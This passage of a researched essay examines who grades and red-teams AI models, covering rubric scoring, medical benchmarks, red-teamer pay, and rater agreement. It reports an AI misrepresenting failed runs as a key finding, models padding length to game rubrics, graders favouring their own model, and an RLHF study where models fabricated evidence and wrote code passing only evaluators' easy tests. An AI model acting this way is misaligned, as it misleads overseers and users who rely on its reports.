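Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had this problem in mind when it tested models on its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October the leading models met 65% of the criteria, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) counts 65% as a failed task. In November Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard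 Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top its index of benchmark results. In one of the October experiments, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return any answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. One such mistake can make a report worthless even if it earns points for its layout, sources and statistics.

For this reason, some newer tests give no partial credit. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which AI agents work with electronic health records in 100 cases. An agent succeeds in a case only if it passes every checkpoint, and there are 6.7 checkpoints per case on average. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the rest, would complete only about half the cases. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with 2,500 cases and 30 criteria for each, gives no credit to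 replies that meet too few criteria.

A second danger is that models learn to satisfy the criteria instead of the purpose behind them. Length is the simplest example, since a reply that covers more is likely to meet more criteria. OpenMFM reports that a more talkative setting of GPT-5.4 made replies about 1,300 characters longer and raised the score by 3.9 points. HealthBench Professional deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which cancels nearly all of that gain. Developers can correct only for tricks they have noticed, and training will tend to produce others. Human raters therefore have to keep reading the high-scoring replies, even as rubrics improve.

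Model graders can also favour their own work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites evidence that a model rates quality too high when it scores with a rubric it wrote, and that this doesn't happen in the same way with rubrics written by people.

Agreement rates can hide this kind of bias. For example, a model grader might agree with experts on 66 of 100 comparisons in which a model and a professional each deserve to win 50. If its 34 mistakes fall evenly on both sides, the result is still 50 to 50. If they all favour the model, the model wins 84 to 16 with the same 66% agreement rate.

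A specific rubric leaves an AI grader less room to favour replies from its own model, because checking whether a reply mentions the kidneys takes little judgement. Favouritism could still affect HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI graded with GPT-5.4, because the winning system also ran on GPT-5.4. ClinConsensus pairs a grader based on GPT-5.1 with a second one, built on a Chinese model and supervised by physicians. A developer could also pay experts to mark a random sample by hand and compare the AI grader's errors for each model. A few hundred items would be enough to detect a large bias, so this check protects quality without creating many jobs.

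### When the model diagnoses better than the doctor

Checking a grader against experts makes sense as long as the experts are usually right. Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in Science in October, announced results that put this in doubt for difficult diagnoses. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis like a panel of doctors (Syzov, 2026, *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnoses in Complex Cases*). The main test used 304 especially hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Park (2026) gives the scores in *"Better Than a Doctor"*.

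| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| New England Journal of Medicine | 83% | 22% without reference materials, 36% with them |
| Emergency admissions | 80% | 47% |

The doctors were generalists working alone, whereas hospitals normally send cases like the journal's to specialists or teams. Microsoft's earlier version of the study also barred its 21 doctors from using textbooks and search engines, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Allowing reference materials closed only a small part of the gap. The test was a simulation and didn't establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports a similar result from a study of actual emergency cases, in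 which an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors.

Suppose one of Microsoft's generalists graded the system on the journal's cases and rejected every diagnosis that differed from their own. If the doctor is right 36% of the time, the system is right 83% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the system would be right and the doctor wrong in about 53 of every 100 cases. The doctor would reject those 53 correct diagnoses and at most 17 incorrect ones, so training on the grades would make the system worse.

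A sensible grader would do better than this, because recognising a rare disease in a set of test results is easier than thinking of it unprompted. But a persuasive explanation for a wrong diagnosis could fool the grader. How much the first effect outweighs the second probably varies a lot between specialities, and developers would have to measure it before relying on doctors who diagnose less accurately than the model.

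Microsoft didn't need a doctor better than its system to score it, because the journal had published the right answers. Other doctors had already worked these out, often using evidence that arrived late in the case. When the right answer eventually becomes known, a developer can buy records of how cases turned out and needs fewer expert opinions. Hospitals hold those records, so developers may pay them rather than doctors, much as they pay companies rather than accountants for old spreadsheets.

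Rubric writers keep their value for longer than people who grade from their own knowledge, because they can take their time, consult colleagues and correct each other. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench Professional this way, and the AI met those criteria more fully than other physicians did when answering alone. But a rubric can't reward a correct point that none of its writers thought of. If they missed an obscure drug interaction, a chatbot that correctly warned of it would earn no points for the warning and might even lose some for length. Models that improved past a certain level would therefore stop getting better scores.

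Some medical questions have no answer that a later test could confirm, such as whether a frail patient should accept a riskier operation for a chance of a longer life. Coyne distinguishes between raters as evidence of the right answer and raters as the authority who decides it. As models get better at medicine, a doctor's evidence becomes less valuable, but the models don't gain the right to decide. Patients have at least as strong a claim to that right as doctors, and they don't need a medical degree to use it.

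Microsoft plans to study the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should provide the next evidence on diagnosis itself. Staff there will presumably check its suggestions during their normal shifts, so no data vendor will count them among its experts.

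## Red-teamers, from crowdworkers to specialists

Red-teamers look for failures that a rubric's writers didn't think of. A few years ago Anthropic could hire a few hundred people for this on a crowdwork site. Developers now also use prize contests, invited experts and salaried researchers.

### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

Anthropic started paying Americans to make its chatbots "behave badly" in November 2021, the same month OpenAI began sending text to Sama in Nairobi. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic used 324 people over eight months, 307 from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. About two-thirds of the 115 who answered a survey had a degree, but Anthropic didn't know what expertise, if any, they had.

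Mechanical Turk workers got $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. They could finish at least two sets an hour, which works out to at least $15 to $19 an hour, when California's minimum wage was $15. Upwork workers got $20 an hour. Together they made 38,961 red-teaming attempts, which cost Anthropic at least $60,000 in wages, or about $1.54 per attempt. At half an hour per set, the work would have taken about 3,900 hours, or two people working full time for a year.

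About 50 of the roughly 320 red-teamers made 80% of the attempts, an average of more than 600 each. At Mechanical Turk rates, they would have earned around $1,000 each. The others averaged 28 attempts and would have earned about $50.

Ganguli and colleagues estimated each red-teamer's skill from how harmful the chatbots' replies were, rather than from the number of attempts, and found that some people were much more effective than others. But workers were paid by the set, which rewarded speed rather than skill. Some reused a template with small changes, which produced many attempts but little new information.

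The project also showed the limits of a general crowd. Some workers asked about weapons or drugs, and judging whether the replies were dangerous required knowledge of chemistry that they may not have had. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found kinds of failure that the crowd's data lacked. Among the models trained with RLHF, the larger ones were harder to break, an early sign that successful attacks would require more skill or more time.

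### Contractors, invited experts and contestants

Data vendors now hire red-teamers by the hour, at a median advertised rate of $90 for jobs open to US residents, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. The job title covers very different skills. July AI advertises for "writers, storytellers and creative thinkers" in *AI Red Teamer*. Scale AI, by contrast, recommends that cybersecurity experts judge whether the software a model has built is dangerous (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*).

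Developers invite specialists for more sensitive tests. OpenAI chose experts in particular fields to test its image generator, DALL·E 2. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs private sessions for leading developers, sometimes with models that lack their usual safeguards. Gray Swan vets the participants, who sign non-disclosure agreements, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Those agreements make it hard for outsiders to count these experts or find out what they earn.

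Public events are at the other extreme. One at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023 drew more than 2,000 people. Visitors take part mainly out of interest, so organisers get a broad range of people but only a little of each person's time.

Prize competitions fall in between. In spring 2025 Gray Swan set almost 2,000 people against AI agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that they made 1.8 million attempts in a month, about 62,000 of which succeeded. The prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a model. They totaled $171,800, or less than ten cents per attempt. In 2022 Anthropic paid about 16 times as much per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The difference in pay for effort is smaller than this suggests, because a contestant can try the same text on several models in seconds, but contestants are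 not paid for attempts that fail.

In a bug bounty, too, a company pays a set amount for a verified flaw and nothing for the search. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a contest from the same year in which people tried to make a bank's AI agent send money to a recipient it wasn't allowed to pay. The organisers offered $500, $1,000 and $5,000 for the three hardest levels. Nobody won the $5,000, so the organisers paid at most $1,500 in prizes for 4,371 attempts. The failed attempts were also useful to them, as evidence that the strictest controls worked.

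| Arrangement | People | Pay | How evenly it was spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd, 2021–22 | 324 | $15 to $20 an hour | About 50 people made 80% of the attempts |
| Gray Swan contest, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 in prizes | $86 each on average, but paid by leaderboard |
| Bank-agent contest, 2026 | 1,128 sessions | $6,500 in prizes | 77% of the money unclaimed |
| Gray Swan contest, October 2026 | Drawn from a community of 15,000 | $300,000 in prizes | $20 per community member, also paid to winners |

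The 15,000 people are members of Gray Swan's channel on Discord, a chat service. Like Outlier's account holders, they are potential workers, and many may never enter a contest. The prizes are attractive to someone with a salary and a free weekend, but they are too uncertain for almost anyone to live on. The top performer in Gray Swan's early contests was a lawyer in Melbourne.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work. In 2024 contestants only had to outwit a chatbot, and clever ones could usually defeat even the best-protected models within about a day. Testing agents that browse the web and use other software takes more technical knowledge. Fredrikson said the community would be shrinking if Gray Swan hadn't worked hard to keep people interested.

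However, he thinks that an undergraduate in a non-technical subject could become competent without years of experience. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates, and it invites top performers to join paid projects. This is one of the market's few deliberate routes from crowd work to expert work. Its value will depend on how many people Gray Swan invites and how much work it gives them, because the company needs contestants and so has an incentive to advertise a career even if few people get one.

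### Researchers on a salary

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that co-sponsored the 2025 contest and helped to judge it, employs red-teamers permanently. Its *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, listed salaries from £65,000 for junior researchers to £145,000 for the most senior. The institute also pays a pension contribution of almost 29% of base salary.

At $1.30 to the pound, the lowest salary is about $84,500. A contractor on $90 an hour would need 18 paid hours a week, all year, to match it. The contractor's hourly rate looks higher, but the researcher also gets paid holidays, parental leave and an income that continues after a project ends.

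The institute was looking for people who had done research on large language models, could write good research code and had published at leading machine-learning conferences, though it gave these as examples rather than strict requirements. The lawyer from Melbourne would probably still struggle to get the job, despite having beaten everyone else at breaking models, because it requires designing experiments and building tools as well as finding faults.

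There are few such jobs. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, but they also study subjects such as persuasion and alignment, so its red team must be much smaller. The institute's *Current openings* page listed eight jobs, at least four of which were general invitations to express interest. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £70,179 to £85,000 in 2026 for a post in its Offensive Security Unit lasting only two years. Independent evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research also need people who can run experiments on models, and probably recruit from the same small pool.

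Red-teamers employed by an organization don't always have much status. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work, mostly at technology companies and universities. Their average age was 26, and more than half had under a year's experience. One team consisted of four part-time interns. On a government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system.

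Developers usually brought in red-teamers after building the product, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. Two interviewees said their bosses had wanted the defenders to win. Some others only checked whether a model would produce words from a list, which had 4,000 to 5,000 terms for one government chatbot. The interviewees came through social media and personal contacts, so they may not be typical. But their accounts suggest that red-teaming needs independence as well as skill, because an intern is in a weak position to delay a launch.

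### What software can do

Software has taken over much of the repetitive work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, a 2026 comparison of human and automated exercises, found that organisers limit people by time, from 30 minutes to two weeks, and programs by the number of prompts or attempts. Extending an automated search takes more computing power but adds nothing to wages. The AI Security Institute's advert lists automated methods of attacking and evaluating safeguards first among its sample projects, so its researchers spend at least part of their time automating what Anthropic's crowdworkers did by hand.

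Automating the search for unacceptable answers makes more sense as models become safer. Oathout and colleagues gave several models 1,849 prompts about misusing cyber tools. The leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gave an unacceptable answer to 44% of them, and the two best closed models to under 1%. Someone trying similar prompts one at a time would need two or three, on average, to get an unacceptable answer from the open-weight model and more than 100 to get one from either closed model. A skilled person would do better by adapting after each refusal, but a program can try the easy prompts first and the person can take over where the program fails.

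AI also does much of the first-round judging. In the 2025 contest, AI systems gave the initial verdicts, and experts from the British institute and its American counterpart were available for appeals. If people had spent a minute on every attempt, the judging would have taken 30,000 hours, or 15 people working full time for a year.

Successful attacks, like rubrics, can be reused. The organisers selected 4,700 from the contest and ran them against 19 models, including some that weren't in the contest. The whole prize pool works out to about $37 for each attack in the collection, and testing another model requires no new contestants. The collection will become less useful as developers fix the weaknesses it exposes, so the organisers plan to update it through further contests. That will keep some demand for people, but for occasional original work rather than a steady job.

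Software has begun to compete for the prizes. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, describe an AI agent that came first in several hacking contests in 2025. It won $50,000 at one of them by solving 41 of 45 problems. The entrants were breaking into prepared computer systems rather than testing AI models, and set puzzles suit software better than an open-ended search does. Still, people who hoped to make money from routine security puzzles now have to compete with very cheap software.

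People are harder to replace at deciding what counts as harm. Anthropic asked three reviewers to judge each of 1,000 conversations from its 2022 project. The reviewers and the original worker had a kappa of 0.49 on whether the attack had succeeded, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, they agreed about 75% of the time. More ratings wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, because Anthropic had deliberately left "harmful" undefined.

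For this reason, Oathout and colleagues recommend agreeing on what counts as a violation before testing starts. Most people who ask a model for security help are defending a network, so a model that refuses them has also failed. Defining a violation takes security experts and people who understand the law and the product's users, but only a few of them, because a model grader can apply their definition as it would a rubric.

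Specialists are also needed to judge whether dangerous-looking instructions would work. A chatbot can describe a laboratory procedure fluently but get a crucial step wrong, and a biologist might notice the error when a generalist rater would not. For the most dangerous subjects, a developer can't wait to see whether the instructions work, so it relies on expert opinion more than it would for a medical diagnosis that a later test will confirm.

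Eleven of 15 red-teamers in the Chinese interviews had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, and some called them inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. Some of that distrust may have faded as the tools improved. One interviewee described a more lasting role for people, supplying the first examples and principles in a field where a tool has nothing to learn from. The doctors who corrected draft rubrics played a similar role.

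### Strain and support

Red-teamers may read material as disturbing as the text that harmed labellers in Nairobi, and they also have to imagine the harm and try to bring it about. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) identifies this "antagonistic imagination" as a distinct source of strain and notes that little research existed on its effects. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red-teamers' unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety issue, which would make them the employer's responsibility as well as the worker's.

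Anthropic's 2022 project is the encouraging case. Anthropic warned people about the content and let them choose their own topics. The reviewers, who read conversations other people had started, could preview each one and skip it. Anthropic paid them by the hour, without quotas, and they could talk to each other and the researchers on Slack. In a survey, they rated how upset the work made them at an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and several said they enjoyed it. The evidence is thin, with 49 responses from a group of 15. The survey was also optional and asked only about tasks people had just finished, so it could easily have missed anyone who had quit or whose distress built up slowly.

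By contrast, most of the companies in the Chinese interviews offered no formal psychological support. One red-teamer said that "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Images and video were especially hard on people. At one company, men who were uncomfortable checking AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Support is often missing in the United States too, where AWU-CWA and TechEquity list a lack of mental health protections among data workers' problems.

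Choice probably explains much of the contrast. Anthropic's reviewers could skip a conversation without giving a reason, while the women at the Chinese company had become the default team for material their colleagues had refused. Any vendor could cheaply offer a preview button and hourly pay. Counselling is harder to arrange for a contestant working alone at home, who has no employer to ask for it.

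## How the workforce affects the quality of feedback

Low pay, short time limits and distressing material can affect the labels as well as the people who produce them. Developers seldom notice, because careful and careless judgements both reach them as a click on reply A or reply B. Feedback goes wrong for four main reasons, and hiring experts reliably fixes only one of them, lack of knowledge.

| Problem | Example | Does hiring an expert fix it? |
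|---|---|---|
| The rater lacks knowledge | A Google contractor judging ginkgo as a treatment for a movement disorder | Usually, if the question is in the expert's field |
| The rater lacks time | A Telus worker with five minutes to check a three-hour video | Only if the expert gets more time |
| The rater asks a chatbot | Contributors pasting ChatGPT text into Scale's project for Google | No, though an expert may notice more of its mistakes |
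| Competent raters disagree | Two people with different views on whether a chatbot should take political sides | No, and experts with similar backgrounds may hide the disagreement |

Disagreement among raters isn't a fault in itself, but the developer spoils the data by treating the minority as mistaken or by hiring people so alike that they never disagree.

### How often raters agree

The usual check on raters is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. In early work on Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that raters agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% for the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data. A separate group from the same vendors, who hadn't taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening evidently didn't select people who agreed more with one another,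 though it may have selected better raters.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower figure for Anthropic, about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. Anthropic hadn't filtered workers by how often they agreed with the researchers. Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers assessed them mainly on how varied and sophisticated their conversations with the model were, expecting good writers to be good judges.

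Kappa, the statistic from Anthropic's red-teaming project, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, a rate of 73% gives a kappa of 0.46 and a rate of 63% gives 0.26.

The agreement rate also gives a rough idea of accuracy. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, and two raters each find it with probability *q* and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

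agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

At 73% agreement, each rater is right about 84% of the time. At 63%, each is right about 75% of the time.

Pooling several labellers' choices removes some of these mistakes. When Stiennon's team took the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If the labellers had made their mistakes independently, agreement would have been about 78%, so their mistakes seem to have been largely independent. But this calculation can't detect mistakes that the researchers made too.

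Some disagreement can be reduced without hiring more qualified raters. The same researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Contractors who work alone seldom get to discuss their ratings. Clearer questions can also help. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found that crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall verdict, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately.

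Recent figures are no better. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support their users' agency, had 468 people from the crowdwork site Prolific rate 900 replies. On Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa, each person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32, while OpenAI's o3 model reached 0.58 with the human average. The researchers read the cases where people and o3 differed and tended to side with o3. They suspected that the workers had known too little or spent too little time.

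*SHARD* (2026) paid experienced Mechanical Turk workers $12 an hour to compare 50 pairs of replies. Their kappa for helpfulness was 0.48. That would correspond to 74% agreement on a two-way choice, about the same as InstructGPT's contractors, but the Mechanical Turk workers could also declare a tie. Professionals with far more time don't necessarily agree more often. GDPval's graders agreed on 71% of comparisons that took more than an hour each. The tasks differ too much to show a trend, but higher pay and credentials have not eliminated disagreement.

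### Errors that raters share

A high agreement rate among raters is reassuring only if they make their mistakes independently. If nobody in a group of generalists knows that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys, they may all choose a more fluent reply that omits this risk. Hiring ten more people like them would then make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

Working conditions could also lead raters to make the same errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that sustained stress may change what raters prefer, and that the preferences of colleagues under the same conditions may change in the same direction. Someone who moves between labelling violent text and comparing chatbot replies could carry the strain from one task into the other.

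In the earlier ibuprofen example, 73% of raters choose the careful reply, and the reward model scores it one point above the breezy one. Suppose half the labels come from tired raters, who choose the careful reply only 40% of the time because it takes longer to read. The careful reply's share then falls to 56.5%, and the gap in scores shrinks from 1 to ln(0.565 / 0.435), or 0.26. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions would only give a more precise estimate of the smaller gap.

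The paper proposes a method but has no data from raters. It sets out five testable predictions, an audit procedure and a plan for a pilot study on publicly available models. One proposed warning sign, a model that offers early and intense emotional validation, would be weak evidence about raters because a developer can also make a chatbot effusive on purpose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with less on preference comparisons.

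A vendor could test the idea more directly by giving raters the same comparisons in random order across a shift, then checking whether choices on each item differ between the first hour and the last. Vendors that log when each item opens already have much of the data they need.

### Persuading evaluators who are short of time

Competent people can also make the same mistake because the model has learned what they fail to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reading comprehension and programming. People judged answers the model gave before and after reinforcement learning, without being told which version had produced them.

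For the reading task, 35 evaluators from Upwork saw a story, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes per question, but the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading. For the programming task, ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

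The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models. One imitated human verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot had shown that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | All judgements that were mistaken, before and after |
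|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier.

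The trained reading model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the few tests people tried. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the official tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

More raters would not have reduced the error rate. If each rater is wrong 58.5% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of three will be wrong 63% of the time.

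However, the training setup may have caused much of the effect. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story. The model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the model could get more reward only by sounding convincing.

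They then repeated the training with a newer model, full stories and other changes, using the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas earlier it had fallen as reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retest the other two setups. Wen and colleagues told them that the information was left out deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check everything either.

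The experiment is therefore good evidence that capable people given three minutes accept many wrong answers from a model trained to sound right, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Still, the critics consider the risk plausible, and bad working conditions could recreate the fault they found. If raters have no time to open the source, a reward model trained on their choices learns little about whether an answer is true.

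### When raters ask a chatbot

A rater who is short of time may let a chatbot do the task. Contributors pasted ChatGPT text into Scale's project for Google even though they were working on a programme meant for experts, so recruiting by credential offers little protection. Scale's documents don't show how common this is elsewhere, and surveys would probably understate it, since raters who admit it could lose their accounts. Mercor's screenshots might show a chatbot on the contractor's computer but not one on a phone.

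AI can also influence people who do the work themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowdworkers labelled themes in transcripts of community conversations, such as vaccine hesitancy or the influence of family. Five people labelled each of 200 passages on their own. Other groups of five saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama, either as text or already highlighted on the screen. One group knew the suggestions came from AI.

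The suggestions saved no time. People working alone took 54 seconds per item on the main set of passages, while those with suggestions took 66 to 91, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. In most conditions, people with suggestions felt more confident. They followed the suggestions often enough to change the overall pattern of labels. The models scored higher when the researchers treated the new labels as the correct answers, because these supposedly human labels had moved towards the models' own answers.

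Inattention doesn't explain well why raters followed the suggestions. Participants answered about 12% of the comprehension checks incorrectly, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. The task required interpretation, and several labels may be reasonable in such tasks, so raters checking plain facts might follow suggestions less.

Undisclosed AI use would also make agreement rates misleading. Suppose two raters who normally agree 73% of the time send the same half of their items to the same chatbot and copy its verdicts. If the chatbot answers consistently, they will agree on all of that half and on 73% of the rest, or 86.5% overall. The vendor could report higher quality even though the developer received half as much human judgement. If the developer used these labels to check a model grader, it would partly be comparing one AI system with another.

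### Wrong answers from experts

Experts can be wrong about facts in their own field, especially when someone pays them to write questions that models can't answer. The best-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a collection of very difficult academic questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which had a $500,000 prize pool. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and one to three people with graduate-level training then reviewed each one.

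In 2025 FutureHouse, a research group that builds AI for science, used AI analysis and human review to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading* reports that about 29% of the official answers conflicted with published research or were misleading. The exam's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question, and the organisers hadn't required them to check the answer fully.

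Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper. They ran their own review of chemistry, biology and health questions and found that experts disputed about 18% of them. They argued that this is normal for questions at this level, since doctors also often disagree about complex cases, and that counting a question as disputed when only one reviewer dissents inflates the rate.

The objection has some merit. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of correct answers, at least one will object to 27% of them, but a majority will object to only 3%. Even so, an 18% dispute rate is high for a test that supplies the official answers, and some disputed answers were wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) later examined a subset of problematic questions in detail. Most were clearly posed, but only about half of the official answers were fully valid, and invalid written explanations outnumbered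 valid ones.

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong official answers. A model almost always "fails" such a question, because even a correct reply won't match the official answer. Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer and models fail 95% of those. The share of wrong official answers among the questions kept then depends on how well models do on the questions whose official answers are correct.

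| Sound questions the model fails | Surviving questions with a wrong official answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 50% |

The experts in this example are equally careful in the first and last rows, but the model in the last row is better, so fewer sound questions stump it. The same applies to the stumpers that Mercor's contractors write. If a bad stumper gets into the training data, training penalizes the model for correct answers. Developers therefore need more expert time to check questions as models improve, and a few minutes per question will not be enough.

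### Whether higher pay helps

Higher pay can attract people who know more and gives them a reason to stay, but it can't help someone read a 15-minute story in three minutes. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for each correct judgement on the reading task and $1.50 for each incorrect one. At 20 judgements an hour, that is $30 to $60, well above the $15 hourly median in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of American data workers. Their evaluators had a financial reason to be accurate but still accepted most of the trained model's wrong answers.

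This doesn't show that pay makes no difference, because the researchers didn't test a lower rate. They didn't compare time limits either, but the correct answers for the stories came from groups of three to five people who had worked without a limit. Although those people didn't face a model's misleading arguments, their results suggest that careful readers without special credentials can answer the questions if they have time to read.

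Dube and colleagues used randomised pay experiments on Mechanical Turk to measure how much work people would take on, not how well they did it. A controlled test of quality would use a few hundred items whose answers had held up under untimed review. The vendor would recruit everyone through the same advert, then randomly assign them to $20 or $40 an hour, and to five minutes per item or no time limit. If accuracy rose with pay only when there was no limit, higher pay would be helping people who had time to take more care. Advertising the job at different rates would be a separate experiment, because a higher advertised rate also changes who applies.

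A fixed budget can often buy either several quick judgements or one slow one. If a rater with five minutes is right 70% of the time, a majority of three such raters is right 78% of the time, provided their errors are independent. Paying one person for 15 minutes is better if the extra time raises their accuracy above 78%. If the three quick raters all make the same mistakes, the slower rater needs to beat only 70%.

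Some contractors, such as Mercor's, don't record their overtime, so vendors may not know how much time good work takes. If so, quality will fall once contractors stop working the extra hours for free.

### Professionals judging for everyone

Better pay and more time should help raters judge questions that have a right answer. But many of the questions that shape a chatbot's behaviour don't have one, such as how bluntly it should tell a frightened person that a treatment probably won't work.

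Earlier research on labelling gives good reason to think that the choice of people affects the feedback. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work showing that labellers' beliefs and identities affect which language they call toxic, and that datasets and models align more closely with Western, white, university-educated and younger people. Professionals who work by the hour for data vendors are also a narrow group. All have many years of education, and most of Mercor's contractors live in the United States.

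Drawing raters from a narrow profession instead of the broad public can make the data look better while making it less representative. Suppose 60% of the public would accept a certain joke from a chatbot and 40% would find it offensive. Two randomly chosen members of the public would agree 52% of the time. If 90% of a group of professionals would accept the joke, two of them would agree 82% of the time. A manager comparing agreement rates would choose the professionals, and the reward model would learn to favour the joke by 2.2 points, compared with 0.4 points if it were trained on a representative sample.

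Coyne argues that agreement among raters is the wrong test when they represent a population's views or have authority to decide for it. Agreement is a suitable test when raters are all trying to establish the same fact or copy the designers' choices. To learn what a community thinks, a developer should keep the proportion of raters on each side, not just the majority verdict, and may need to give more weight to groups with few members in the sample. The raters' role also depends on the question. They give evidence about other people when they answer "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?", but they make a decision when they answer whether the system should be able to produce the text.

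One reply is that professionals have relevant experience. A palliative-care doctor has seen how hundreds of patients react to bad news, while a random member of the public may never have thought about it. This experience is a good reason to have the doctor explain the options and their likely effects, but patients who have received such news also know something the doctor doesn't.

Developers that replace generalists with professionals may lose less diversity of judgement than the change in headcount suggests, because they weren't making much use of it. InstructGPT's contractors came from more countries than Mercor's typically do, but OpenAI had selected them partly for agreement with its own researchers. *SHARD* took raters from only four English-speaking countries. A worker with an insecure job, a strict guideline and a quota of tasks also has little freedom to express a different view.

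Developers could ask a random sample of a few thousand people to spend an hour or two each on questions of value. This would be a better remedy than bringing back the old crowd workers, and it would cost little compared with what developers already spend on experts.

### What flawed grades teach a model

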